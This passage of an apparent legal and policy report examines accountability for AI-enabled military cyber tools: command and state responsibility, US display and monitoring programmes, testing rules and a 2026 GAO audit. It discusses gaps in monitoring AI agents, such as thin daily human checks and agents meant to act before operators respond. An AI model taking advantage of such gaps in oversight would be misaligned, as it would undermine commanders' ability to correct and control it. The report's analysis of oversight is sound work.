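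How much a dashboard matters in law depends on the exact wording of the test of knowledge, which lawyers often shorten to "knew or should have known". In the *Čelebići* case of 2001, the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal required that information putting the superior on notice had been available to him, even if he had not read it. Merely failing to seek such information was not enough to convict him. The statute of the International Criminal Court goes further and covers military commanders who "should have known" in the circumstances. Under the tribunal's test, an unread alert could help to convict a commander, while a commander with no dashboard might escape liability. This gives a commander who wants to avoid liability a reason to prefer fewer displays, which is another argument for requiring forces to provide them.

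The best-known case is that of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whose troops killed tens of thousands of civilians in the Philippines near the end of the Second World War. An American military commission sentenced him to death for failing to control them, and the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 1946. The Lieber Institute's account of its September 2025 panel cites the case as a basis for commanders' duties but describes it as controversial.

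Two Supreme Court justices dissented. One of them, Frank Murphy, objected that nobody had charged Yamashita with ordering the crimes or even knowing about them. He also argued that American forces had deliberately destroyed Yamashita's communications and then punished him for losing control of his troops. Defenders of the verdict reply that the atrocities were so widespread that he must have known. Murphy's argument would help a cyber commander if the enemy had jammed the data feed, because commanders should not be punished for missing an alert that never arrived. It would help less if the commander noticed that the feed had stopped and let an agent keep working for another six hours.

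American officers also face a much broader responsibility within the army. A US Army regulation quoted by the Lieber Institute makes commanders "responsible for everything their command does or fails to do". Under such a rule, a general can dismiss a commander for poor supervision without proving a crime.

### State responsibility

Command responsibility does not fit a tool that makes an error on its own. Software cannot commit a crime, so there may be no guilty subordinate whose acts the commander failed to prevent. The commander's own duties still apply, and the state may also be responsible.

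Under Article 91 of Protocol I, a state is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation for violations. The clinic's government would have to show a breach, but would not need to show which officer was at fault or prove criminal intent. If everyone took all feasible precautions and the tool was still wrong, the state may owe the clinic nothing under these rules.

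| Kind of responsibility | Who answers | How the 02:15 alert matters |
|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | The state | Helps to show that a feasible check was available and nobody made it |
| Individual crime | The person who ordered or carried out the attack | Helps to show what that person knew, but may not prove intent |
| Command responsibility | The superior of a person who committed a crime | Matters only if it pointed to the subordinate's crime |
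| Military discipline | Anyone who neglected a duty | May be enough if standing orders required a response |

Responsibility can also extend to the people who supply information. Quéguiner writes that a decision to attack involves as many levels of liability as there are links in the chain. Intelligence services are liable for unreliable information, while those who decide are liable if they misuse reliable information through incompetence, negligence or bad faith. By analogy, an engineer who silenced the address monitor to avoid being disturbed at night would be more at fault than a commander who had no way of knowing.

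In *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, Canadian law professor Leah West (2024) argues that the existing doctrines of command and state responsibility are sufficient for military AI. She thinks the main task is to give commanders the predictability, training and discipline they need before they can answer for a system. Her argument about the rules is persuasive, but the rules work only if someone can prove what happened. In a cyber operation, the attacking force often holds the only detailed log and will probably classify it. A clinic whose computers were disabled by the operation may never learn that there was an alert.

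### Does speed excuse a missing check?

Participants in the November 2025 workshop argued that speed can make it reasonable to rely on an AI output without checking it. Their argument follows from the meaning of feasibility. If an intruder will reach a power station's controls in 40 seconds, a defender cannot wait 25 minutes for an analyst. A force that insisted on human review of every output might also lose to an adversary that did not.

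The reply is that a force should not benefit from haste it chose. Article 57(2) binds both those who plan an attack and those who decide on it, and a decision to operate faster than people can follow is part of the plan. Quéguiner accepts that forces need quicker procedures for targets that appear suddenly, but says these must leave room for practical precautions. He cites Human Rights Watch, which found that in the 2003 Iraq war estimates of civilian harm usually worked well for targets planned in advance, but that there was too little time for sudden targets and the bombing was often disproportionate.

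Much depends on who set the deadline. The intruder imposed the 40 seconds at the power station, whereas the force chose 03:00 for its attack on the port and could move it to 03:15. A good military reason to move fast could justify leaving out human review between batches, for instance if the navy's defenders would disconnect their machines within seconds of the first strike.

The need for speed might excuse a missing human review, but it would not explain why the software did not confirm each address just before sending the command. That check might take a fraction of a second, and the force had weeks to build it.

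### The objection that numbers replace judgement

Some lawyers worry that dashboards will weaken the judgement they are supposed to support. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) warns that AI-based decision support may reduce proportionality to a numerical calculation and push aside ethical deliberation and legal reasoning. The result could be an unlawful decision that an algorithm appears to justify.

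One of her examples is the Non-combatant Casualty Value, the American threshold of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed approval from a higher level. It was meant to pass difficult decisions upwards. But a commander with a limit of ten may start to treat nine expected deaths as acceptable even when the target is barely worth attacking, which the law does not allow.

People can also use numbers to justify a decision they have already made. Suppose the port dashboard estimates 18 civilian machines, over the limit of 15. Staff change an assumption about the address data, run the estimate again and get 14. The commander then approves the attack, which everyone wanted from the start, and has a printout showing that it was within the limit.

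One argument for dashboards is that Article 51(5)(b) already requires a forecast of civilian harm. A commander without a display still has to make one, perhaps from memory and instinct, and nobody else can check it. Dorsey acknowledges that these tools can improve commanders' situational awareness and sometimes help protect civilians by preventing violations. Many of the facts on a dashboard also involve no moral judgement. One example is whether an address has moved since midnight, which a commander needs to know before weighing anything.

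Much of the risk depends on how the tool presents its estimate of harm. A range leaves the commander to decide whether the harm would be excessive, whereas "Harm score 14, limit 15, approved" makes that decision for the commander. Even a well-designed estimate can anchor the commander's thinking, since people tend to stay close to the first number they see. To counter this, the commander could write down what the attack should achieve and how much harm would be too much before seeing the estimate. The log should keep every run of the estimate and the assumptions that changed between runs, so that an investigator can see how a score went from 18 to 14.

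### Do good records make people less honest?

An officer who expects a prosecutor to read the log may write less in it. Staff may discuss doubts by telephone, record only safe phrases, or avoid asking an engineer questions that could have awkward answers. Others may protect themselves by passing every minor alert to the commander, which makes the important ones harder to find.

These costs affect some records more than others. Software can record when an alert appeared, who opened it and when the command went out without relying on anyone's honesty, but explanations such as "I assumed the addresses were fixed" depend on people's willingness to speak. Civil aviation deals with this by separating safety investigations, which aim to prevent future accidents, from proceedings that assign blame. Armed forces could do the same for honest mistakes with cyber tools, but they could not promise immunity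 for war crimes, since commanders have a duty to report breaches.

Detailed records also help honest officers. If the commander ordered the check at 02:16 and the analysts wrongly confirmed the clinic's addresses, the log is the best evidence that the commander took the alert seriously. Without it, the commander would rely on witnesses' memories of a busy night, and some witnesses may have reasons to blame someone else.

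## Monitoring software and command displays built so far

The 02:15 port alert is fictional, but armed forces have built some of the parts that could produce one like it. The United States has worked for more than a decade on displays for commanding cyber operations, and has separately developed software that monitors AI models. The displays mostly show commanders the state of networks, teams and missions, while the monitoring results mostly go to engineers.

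### From Plan X to Project IKE

In the early years of American cyber operations, teams drew their plans on whiteboards and carried handwritten notes to a central desk to report progress. According to the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, almost every unit had a story about a tired hacker who leaned on a whiteboard and erased a battle plan. In 2012 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced Plan X, a program to replace the whiteboards with software.

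The Army wanted a shared picture of cyberspace like the one commanders have of a battlefield. According to the U.S. Army's *X Marks the Spot*, this picture had to include the status of weapons, friendly and enemy activity, and a way to direct cyber effects. Federal Times (2016) reported that Frank Pound, who managed the project for DARPA, also wanted to increase confidence in missions through "grounded metrics and a quantification of capabilities".

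Pound demonstrated a version in September 2018, using made-up data. Charts showed each cyber team's members and who reported to whom, next to a stream of network activity. A commander could click on a hacker to see that person's skills and past successes. An older system, Centropy, also focused on people and showed commanders which teams were ready for a mission (C4ISRNET, 2019). These accounts do not mention a similar record of each AI tool's successes and failures, which would have come close to what participants in the November 2025 workshop wanted.

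The Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office then took over Plan X, renamed it Project IKE, and told the main contractor, Two Six Labs, to use machine learning to make more predictions. IKE could express a mission's chance of success as a percentage, and was meant to give a second number for the risk of collateral damage, such as harm to civilian networks connected to the target. On most days, IKE's feed filled two of the three 20-foot screens in the operations centre that US Cyber Command shares with the National Security Agency.

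So commanders did receive an AI forecast, and the second number resembles the estimate of civilian harm that the proportionality rule requires. But the Center's article gives no figure for how often IKE's forecasts came true, and the programme's details are classified.

Edward Cardon, who led the Army's cyber forces from 2013 to 2016, had often sought permission for operations when he could only guess their odds of success, and was often refused. He said IKE categorised risk in a way that gave him "a pretty good level of confidence". In the same article, Ben Buchanan of Georgetown University warned that people are tempted to assume a number is rigorous because it came from a computer. A precise forecast can help an operation win approval even if the risk is unchanged.

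Testing whether IKE was calibrated would also have been hard, because real missions were rare. Cardon recalled that the Obama administration approved only a handful of offensive operations. Even if a force had run ten missions, each with a forecast 80 percent chance of success, and eight had succeeded, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 44 to 97 percent. Developers also sent Cyber Command a new version of IKE every three weeks. Whenever an update changed the forecasting model, earlier missions became weaker evidence of the new model's accuracy.

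Cardon had become enthusiastic about automation in 2016, when he watched an autonomous hacking system called Mayhem win a DARPA contest. Early in the contest, Mayhem had stopped producing attacks and repairs. Its designers asked to restart it and the other teams refused, but it recovered by itself. Most of the audience never knew anything had gone wrong. A display that showed IKE's odds but not faults in the software that calculated them could mislead a commander in the same way.

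### Cyber Command's present display

IKE later became part of Joint Cyber Command and Control (JCC2), Cyber Command's programme for planning and directing operations. C4ISRNET reported at the time that commanders would use IKE to map networks, command forces and assess the readiness of teams. HigherGov's *Joint Cyber Command and Control (JCC2)*, a summary of Pentagon budget papers, lists the programme's aims as situational awareness, battle management and faster planning, but not measuring the reliability of AI components. JCC2 may still include IKE's forecasts, but if so, their accuracy is not public.

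The Air Force's budget for JCC2 reached $86.6 million in 2023 and has been zero since 2024, though the programme continues. HigherGov lists plans to bring it onto Cyber Command's Unified Platform in 2026. The Pentagon's independent testing office, DOT&E, reported for fiscal year 2025 that JCC2 had begun tests to help evaluate how useful it is in operations.

The same office warned that the armed services were fielding several parts of the wider cyber architecture "with insufficient testing" because their testers could not keep up with constantly changing software. DefenseScoop's *US Cyber Command still lacks dedicated operational test and evaluation* reports that three years earlier the office had found that nobody had planned or funded an operational test of the whole architecture. Independent testers are therefore still working out whether these systems' ordinary functions serve commanders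 well, and a reliability display for AI would add to that work.

Cyber Command requested $138 million for AI in fiscal year 2027, up from $5 million the year before. *CYBERCOM Seeks Funding Increase for AI-Driven Operations* (Jamison, 2026) lists "AI assurance" among the planned uses, along with target development, automated mission planning and malware analysis. The assurance money could pay for monitoring, but the term could equally cover tests that end before a tool enters service.

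### The Army's cyber agents and their human checkers

Soldiers at Army Cyber Command already use two AI tools, NimbusAI and GuardianGPT, to query the Army's store of network data in plain language and turn the results into briefings for commanders. In *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026), an article published by the Army, Captain Ryan Brown explains that soldiers can now concentrate on assessing threats the software has already identified instead of searching for them first. This saves time, but soldiers who spend less time searching will also find fewer of the threats that the software misses. Garrett gives no error rate and does not say whether the briefings indicate uncertainty.

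The Army has published a performance figure for Panoptic Junction, an AI-driven platform that continuously monitors its networks. FedTech's *TechNet Augusta* (2025) reported that a prototype had an 87 percent success rate at detecting malicious activity and that the Army was moving it into a 12-month pilot. In October 2026 Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, put the rate at about 90 percent, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*.

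Neither report gives a false-alarm rate, so the figure does not show how many alerts are real. If one event in 1,000 is malicious, the share of real alerts could be one in 12 when the tool flags 1 percent of harmless events, or nine in ten when it flags 0.01 percent.

The Army's closest equivalent to what the workshop wanted relies on people to check the AI's work. In April 2026 Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington, which trains AI agents for jobs such as exploitation analyst and data engineer. The agents practised in an isolated environment and have since worked on the Army's part of the Pentagon's network. *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (MeriTalk, 2026) reports that every machine team has a daily check-in with a human team, which reviews its work and retrains the agents where necessary. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*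 (Ceder, 2026) reports that a governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. For now, a human remains in the loop for every task.

This is sensible in principle, because an agent should be given independence one task at a time, as it proves reliable, but the volume of work makes it difficult. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. At that rate, an agent does about three months of human work in a day, and the daily check can cover only a small part of it unless the reviewers have software to help them.

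Eubank also said that none of the agents had "strayed to this point". The press reports do not cover how many of the agents' actions anyone examined, what evidence the board sees, how many errors it tolerates, or what would make it withdraw a permission.

These questions will matter more if the Army lets agents respond to attacks by themselves. The agents in its Project Griffin are meant to act before a human operator reaches a keyboard. The Army chose two companies from 108 submissions in October 2026 and is still deciding which actions their agents may take.

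### Test software for engineers

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) runs the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), which develops shared software for testing AI models. According to *CDAO JATIC*, a page by the contractor Kitware, JATIC addresses the problem that defence programmes were building their own test tools with little assurance that these were mature or would work together.

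DataEval, a tool in the JATIC suite, provides metrics for datasets used in image classification and object detection. It can also log drift once a model is in service. Engineers might see from the log, for example, that a drone's camera is now sending pictures of snow to a model tested on summer fields. They would also need an out-of-distribution score to judge a single picture.

DataEval's documentation describes these functions as tools for test and evaluation engineers. A commander who saw a drift value of 0.35 would not know what to do with it. Someone would have to translate it into a statement such as "the tests did not cover snow", and then find out how much worse the model performs in snow. A force that wanted similar monitoring for the port tool would also have to adapt the software, because that tool uses data on installed programs, traffic and user accounts.

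In its 2022 slides *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities*, CDAO was still asking how to equip fielded systems for continuous monitoring and which interventions were appropriate in which circumstances. The second question matters more to a commander, since a drift log is not enough to decide whether to pause an operation. CDAO's self-assessment guide, *Pathway to AI Readiness*, asks programme teams whether they have tools and processes for continuous monitoring and refers them to JATIC. It does not report how many teams have such tools and processes.

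### Project AMMO and faster model updates

The US Navy, for example, uses such tools with a fielded model for mine hunting. Its underwater drones use machine learning to recognise mines and other threats. According to Domino Data Lab, one of the companies involved, the Navy could previously update a drone's recognition software only during hardware maintenance, so a model could stay out of date for months after conditions changed.

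In autumn 2022 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, hired five companies to build prototypes for Project AMMO. Their software tracks, modifies and redeploys machine learning models used on drones. ExecutiveBiz reported that all five would move into production: Arize AI, Domino Data Lab, Fiddler AI, Latent AI and Weights & Biases. Fiddler AI writes in *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%* that the Navy had found it hard to monitor and improve its models once they were in service.

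The published results measure how quickly models can be updated. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that at an exercise in autumn 2023, the Navy and DIU cut the time for a model update from six months to a few days, a 97 percent reduction. Domino claims that retraining now takes six days instead of 12 months, and deployment six days instead of six months. Latent AI claims an 18-fold reduction in update time, or about 94 percent. Both companies have products to sell, and they may be timing different steps.

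None of these figures shows whether the new models are better at recognising mines. On Latent AI's page, Navy commodore Shaun Lieb is quoted as saying his force could update models quickly while "remaining confident in their performance". To judge whether that confidence is justified, a commander would need to know how many mines the old and new models each missed on the same test.

Frequent updates also make test results go out of date sooner. If a model can be replaced every six days, or about 60 times a year, a test that finished 41 days ago, as on the specimen display for the port, could have been run on a model from six versions back. The display would have to show which version is in the drone and which tests that version has passed.

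AMMO suggests that a force could repair a failing cyber tool in days. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reported that the project was expanding beyond mine countermeasures. But the Navy can send a diver or another drone to inspect a suspicious object, and each inspection can provide a correct label for testing and retraining. Cyber forces often have no equivalent way to get correct labels. If a cyber force retrained the port tool every six days without new ones, it might only reproduce the tool's mistakes faster.

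### Maven Smart System and Agent Network

Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, begun in 2017, is already available to commanders throughout the American armed forces. It combines sensor and intelligence feeds in one interface, where users can identify targets, weigh possible responses and track outcomes. Palantir Technologies is the main software integrator. Executive Gov (2026) reports that the Pentagon has used Maven to replace as many as ten older systems and is finding further uses for it in logistics, force readiness and budgeting.

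The Pentagon requested an increase of more than $1.5 billion for fiscal year 2027 to give more people access to Maven. Budget text quoted by DefenseScoop (2026) describes Maven as combining "thousands of discrete data streams". Even if 1,000 independent feeds each work 99.9 percent of the time, at least one is down about 63 percent of the time. A commander needs to know when a target on the screen depends on a feed that is down, but does not need a list of every outage.

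Neither the quoted budget text nor Executive Gov's description mentions such a warning, an error rate for the AI's detections, or an alert when performance falls. Maven may still have the data needed for all three. If users identify targets and track outcomes on the same system, engineers could compare detections with outcomes to calculate how often each type of detection was right. This would be much harder for cyber targets, where ground truth is often missing.

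Agent Network, the Pentagon's June 2026 project, puts AI agents into this kind of work. In its announcement, the Pentagon promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" during both development and fielding. That wording commits it to a process but doesn't set a maximum error rate or a condition for withdrawing an agent. Richard and colleagues divide the methods that could support such promises into those ready for use, those that exist but are unproven for agents, and those that nobody has developed yet. The Pentagon's promise is worth much less if it depends on methods in the last group.

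The Air Force tested a related kind of tool in DASH, a 2025 series of wargames. Two companies' systems produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 battlefield problems in an hour. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that in one test, 97 percent of the AI recommendations were viable, compared with 48 percent of those from American, Canadian and British personnel. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, said that nobody had observed any hallucinations, or incorrect outputs, from the AI.

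These results could help form a baseline, but they come from wargames, not from monitoring in service. At a 3 percent failure rate, about 180 of 6,000 solutions would not be viable, and an officer who spent one minute on each solution would need 100 hours to review all 6,000. Collins does not report how many outputs people checked for hallucinations.

### How close these systems come to the workshop's proposal

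Participants in the November 2025 workshop wanted a display that warns a commander when an AI-enabled cyber tool departs from its expected behaviour. No public account of these systems describes such a display that has been fielded.

| System | Who sees the results | Publicly described measure of AI reliability | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project IKE | Cyber planners and commanders | None; it forecasts missions, but its accuracy is not public | Absorbed into JCC2 |
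| JCC2 | Cyber planners and commanders | None | Under operational testing |
| Task Force Lexington | Human cyber teams and a governance board | Daily human checks, without published error rates | Agents work on Army networks under supervision |
| DataEval | Test engineers | Drift in image data | Software available |
| Project AMMO | Mainly the Navy's model developers | Model monitoring, without published accuracy | In production |
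| Maven Smart System | Commanders and their staffs | None | Fielded widely |
| Agent Network | Commanders | None; a promise of testing and oversight | Launched in June 2026 |

Most of the evidence in the table comes from the forces and companies that built the systems, but it still suggests that the main gap is between engineers and commanders. Engineers can log drift and replace a model within days, and commanders already have large shared displays. The public descriptions do not include a way to turn an engineer's measurement into a warning that a commander can use, such as "the tests did not cover 60 of these machines". This may be partly because Cyber Command's display and the Pentagon's model-testing software belong to separate programmes.

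A classified display could already do all this, but outsiders cannot assess such systems. Cyber Command may privately keep a record of how accurate IKE's forecasts were, and it would have good reason to hide the figures, because they could help an adversary find the conditions in which the tool fails. The table also covers only American programmes, so a suitable display could exist in Britain, the Netherlands, Australia or NATO.

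A force could keep the values on its displays classified but still reveal that its commanders see an error rate, the age of the test evidence and a warning for conditions in which the tool has not been tested.

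## Official requirements to monitor, and how far they are met

Commanders' displays may lack reliability warnings partly because few official rules call for them. Several require monitoring, but they are addressed to programme managers and testers. The strictest American rules also leave out either cyber tools or the generative models behind today's agents.

How binding a rule is depends on the kind of document that contains it. According to slides from CSIAC (2025), a defence information centre, the Pentagon's testing policy uses instructions and manuals to set out what staff must do, and guidebooks to explain how. A senior official may use a memo to give an order or only to express a hope. All of these are internal policy, which the department can change or waive itself, whereas only Congress can change a statute.

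### The 2021 tenets

In a May 2021 memo, the deputy secretary of defense issued six "foundational tenets" for "Responsible AI". They stress department-wide oversight, verification and "real-time monitoring", according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an NPR story carried by KJZZ. The tenet on warfighters' trust also calls for measures of an algorithm's confidence and for user feedback. This comes close to describing a dashboard, but the memo does not specify who would look at it or what they would do about a bad reading.

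Alissa Czyz directed an audit of the department's progress for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates the government for Congress. She told NPR that the tenets are a memo and "not a department instruction", though the department has signalled that staff should implement them. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in 2022 the department divided the tenets into 64 "lines of effort" and assigned each to an office.

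### A testing manual that covers the port tool but not an agent

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) is firmer, and much of it uses the word "must". It has applied since 9 December 2024 to AI-enabled systems that the department acquires.

Under the manual, the test strategy for the port tool would need a monitoring plan to identify changes in the tool's design or surroundings that may require new tests. If the port authority replaced its operating system, for example, someone would have to notice and decide whether the old test results still applied. The programme manager must set the criteria that trigger further tests after fielding. Testers must enable timely detection of data drift and support monitoring of the fielded system, for instance through automatic alerts or a way to disengage it or restore an earlier version. They also assess whether users can recognise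 and react to unexpected behaviour.

These are most of the parts of a dashboard. However, the manual sets no maximum error rate and no deadline for responding to an alert. It also does not require anyone to tell a commander what the monitors have found, so a programme could comply by keeping a drift log that only its engineers read.

The manual also excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and other advanced types until test procedures for them mature. Under this manual, the department therefore requires a monitoring plan for a port tool that labels machines from a fixed set of features, but not for an agent built on a language model that might act inside a network for weeks.

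The department's reason is fair, given the weaknesses of current tests for agents. But a force can keep an agent's logs and rehearse stopping it without a mature test method, so the department could have required both for generative systems straight away.

### A weapons directive that leaves out cyberspace

The best-known American policy on military autonomy is Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems". According to the Department of Defense's summary, the January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, and that a weapon has performed reliably under realistic conditions. The weapon's use of AI must also be consistent with the department's ethical principles and its Responsible AI plan.

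None of this binds the port operation, because the Department of Defense expressly excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", such as malware that chooses its own targets, from the directive. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* confirms the exclusion. An official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) believed the exclusion dated from the original 2012 directive, and said that other policies deal with cyber systems.

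The directive may change soon. According to *Defining Autonomy*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by early September, and yearly reviews after that. CSIS wants the department to treat the whole software chain, from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. If a future version did that and also dropped the exclusion, the directive would cover the port tool even though it only supplies a list.

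One of the "other policies" seems to be the Department of War's *DoWI 3600.03* (2026), an instruction dated 15 July 2026. The Pentagon has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. The instruction governs tests of what the department abbreviates as CEEC. These are apparently cyber capabilities, since the instruction does not alter the National Security Agency's authority to test its own cyber tools for signals intelligence. It includes a form for requesting a waiver of specific test considerations. Waivers can be reasonable, but a commander should be able to see that one exists. If the force never tested the port tool against disguised machines because that test was waived, the display should list disguised machines as untested.

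### Legal review, and tools that are not weapons

Article 36 of Protocol I obliges a party that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States isn't a party, but its own policy requires legal reviews of weapons. The Department of Defense applies this policy to weapons that employ cyber capabilities in its Law of War Manual, but says that not every cyber capability is a weapon. It leaves the military departments to decide which capabilities need a review. The Air Force, for example, added cyber capabilities to its review rules in 2011.

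In the port example, this could leave a gap in legal review. Lawyers would probably review the command that burns out circuits as a weapon, because it does physical damage. The tool that labels the machines produces only a list, so a reviewer could classify it as an intelligence aid and examine it no further. Yet the mistakes about civilians come from that list, while the command does exactly what its designers intended. Reviewing the two together as one means of warfare would be more sensible.

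A review normally comes before a system enters service, and a classic weapons review is mainly about whether the weapon can be used lawfully at all. Legal approval could have expiry conditions, as test evidence can, though Article 36 doesn't require them. Approval of the port tool, for example, could lapse if the supplier changes the model, or if sampled checks put the share of wrong military labels above 5 percent.

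### Allies, declarations and Congress

Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a directive to its own staff on dependable AI, in November 2024. It covers AI systems throughout their life, including in service, and makes named senior officers responsible. NATO's principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, call for testing and assurance throughout the life of an AI application. They also call for the ability to detect unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The NATO principles are commitments among governments, and NATO cannot order a member to install a monitor.

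The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and dozens of states have endorsed it. It says that states should use "processes such as monitoring" to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded in systems that learn or update continuously. The declaration is not legally binding, but it is one of the few international texts that explicitly mention monitoring, and it does not exempt cyber tools.

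Congress has legislated more narrowly. Section 1512 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 orders a department-wide policy on AI security, with standards for testing, auditing and monitoring systems against corruption and unauthorised manipulation. Section 1533 creates a team to write a common framework for assessing AI models. The security policy could give commanders better warning of a poisoned data feed, but it would help little when a tool is wrong about the port without anyone having tampered with it.

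| Instrument | What it asks for in service | How far it binds | Does it reach an AI-enabled cyber tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's Responsible AI tenets (2021) | Real-time monitoring | Memo that the department expects staff to follow | Yes, in general terms |
| Pentagon's AI testing manual (2024) | Monitoring plan, drift detection, support for alerts and fallback | Binding inside the department, open to waiver | A classifier, yes; generative AI, no |
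| Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Human judgement over force; reliable performance | Binding inside the department | No |
| Legal review of weapons | Nothing specific, but reviewers can attach conditions | Treaty duty for parties to Protocol I; policy in the United States | Only if lawyers treat it as a weapon, means or method, or service rules add it |
| JSP 936 (2024) | Assurance throughout the system's life | Binding inside the British ministry | Yes |
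| NATO principles (2021) | Detecting unintended consequences; ability to disengage | Political commitment | Yes |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Monitoring of safety features in systems that learn | Political commitment | Yes |
| US authorisation act (2026), section 1512 | Monitoring against tampering | Statute | Yes, for security |

### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War, signed a strategy that changed the priorities around all of these American rules. In it, the department describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and tells its leaders to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026).

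Two of the strategy's orders matter most for monitoring. The first is that the CDAO must arrange with suppliers for the department to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. This is to be a primary criterion for buying models in future, so a supplier that cannot keep to the timetable is at a disadvantage, though the department did not order every unit to switch models every month. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, lists this criterion among the strategy's main expectations.

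The second order treats "test and evaluation and certification" as a "blocker", along with contracting, hiring and permission to operate on military networks. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and may waive requirements that do not come from a statute. That presumably includes the monitoring plan in the testing manual, but the board could not waive the tampering standards that Congress ordered or the law of armed conflict. Statutes also require operational tests of major weapon programmes, but a small software tool may well fall below that level.

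The analysts in the earlier example could check 12 of the port tool's labels a day, so checking 200 labels for a new model would take them about 17 of the 30 days available. They would also need time to find a suitable network and fix any problems the checks reveal. If a new model arrived every two months, testing at that pace would take up more than a quarter of the year. The force could hire more analysts, test less, or skip some releases.

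The department's leaders argue that models keep getting smarter and more robust, so a unit with last year's model may be using the less reliable one. They want operators to try new systems in the field and report back within days, and they want updates to arrive faster than an enemy can adapt. Hegseth complained that the department's committees work in cycles of months and years, according to KJZZ. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying that barriers in testing and contracting are "now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". The argument for speed is hard to dismiss in cyber defence. If an intruder has found a way past the detector that guards a power station's controls, the controls stay exposed throughout 17 days of careful testing.

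*Governance as a "Blocker"* (2026), a legal commentary on the memo, argues that the strategy sets up a false choice between oversight and speed. Testing used to be a baseline requirement, but with a board that can waive it, testing becomes an exception to negotiate. GAO adds that the Pentagon created Responsible AI partly to speed adoption, on the theory that people are slow to use software they don't trust.

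Much of this dispute depends on how quickly errors show up. Fielding a tool first and correcting it later works if they show up quickly, as they would with software that drafts supply orders, but in offensive cyber operations they often don't. The strategy measures success by deployment speed, usage and effect on missions, and the CDAO will use usage and mission effect to help decide which projects to fund. A tool can be widely used and still mislabel one machine in ten. The strategy's public text does not require monitoring of how reliable a model is once fielded, although there are also classified annexes.

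When the board grants a waiver, it could at least require extra safeguards, and nothing in the strategy prevents this. For example, if it let a new version of the port tool into service with half the usual tests, it could require twice as many random checks in the first month and a note on the commander's screen until those checks were finished.

The department has also become less able to check its own work. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* says GAO reported in June 2026 that the office for independent operational testing was overseeing only 15 of about 110 active programmes on one fast-track buying route. The office had received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand that oversight. Legis1, a site that follows Congress, reports that GAO found staff cuts and reorganisation had affected oversight of 173 weapon programmes. Most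 of those programmes are probably unrelated to cyber tools, but new AI systems would need the same testers.

### What the October 2026 audit found

On 14 October 2026, GAO published a two-year audit of Responsible AI at the Pentagon that a Senate committee had requested. The auditors surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog summary of the audit, lists them as the five armed services (Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps), three defence agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI.

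| Question about the project | Answers from ten respondents |
|---|---|
| Will its outputs be continuously monitored after deployment? | Seven yes, three "don't know" |
| Has your office identified risks in operational use? | Six yes, four no |
| Do any of its requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | Four said none did |
| Does guidance set up an oversight body, or has work on one begun? | Nine yes |
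| Does guidance set up oversight activities, or has work on them begun? | Seven yes |

The figures come from EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), which also reports that every component had taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet.

The auditors found unfinished work and unfilled posts in the organisation behind these projects. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort from 2022 were still incomplete. In February, the Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts, which included one for an AI ethicist. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) contrasts that figure with the division's task of overseeing responsible use across the military. CDAO officials told GAO that the division was supposed to build trust through assessment, testing and monitoring,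 and that it was unlikely to fill the empty posts while the department restructured it.

A council meant to help the services solve such problems together did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four components said they had difficulties during that time that joint discussion could have eased, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. The council has no charter, and GAO thinks it could stop meeting again.

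GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI, which remain open. The department agreed to both new recommendations in an email. By 22 October it had implemented neither, although it had had only eight days and needed to hire seven people. It did not tell NPR when it would implement them.

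### What ten answers can support

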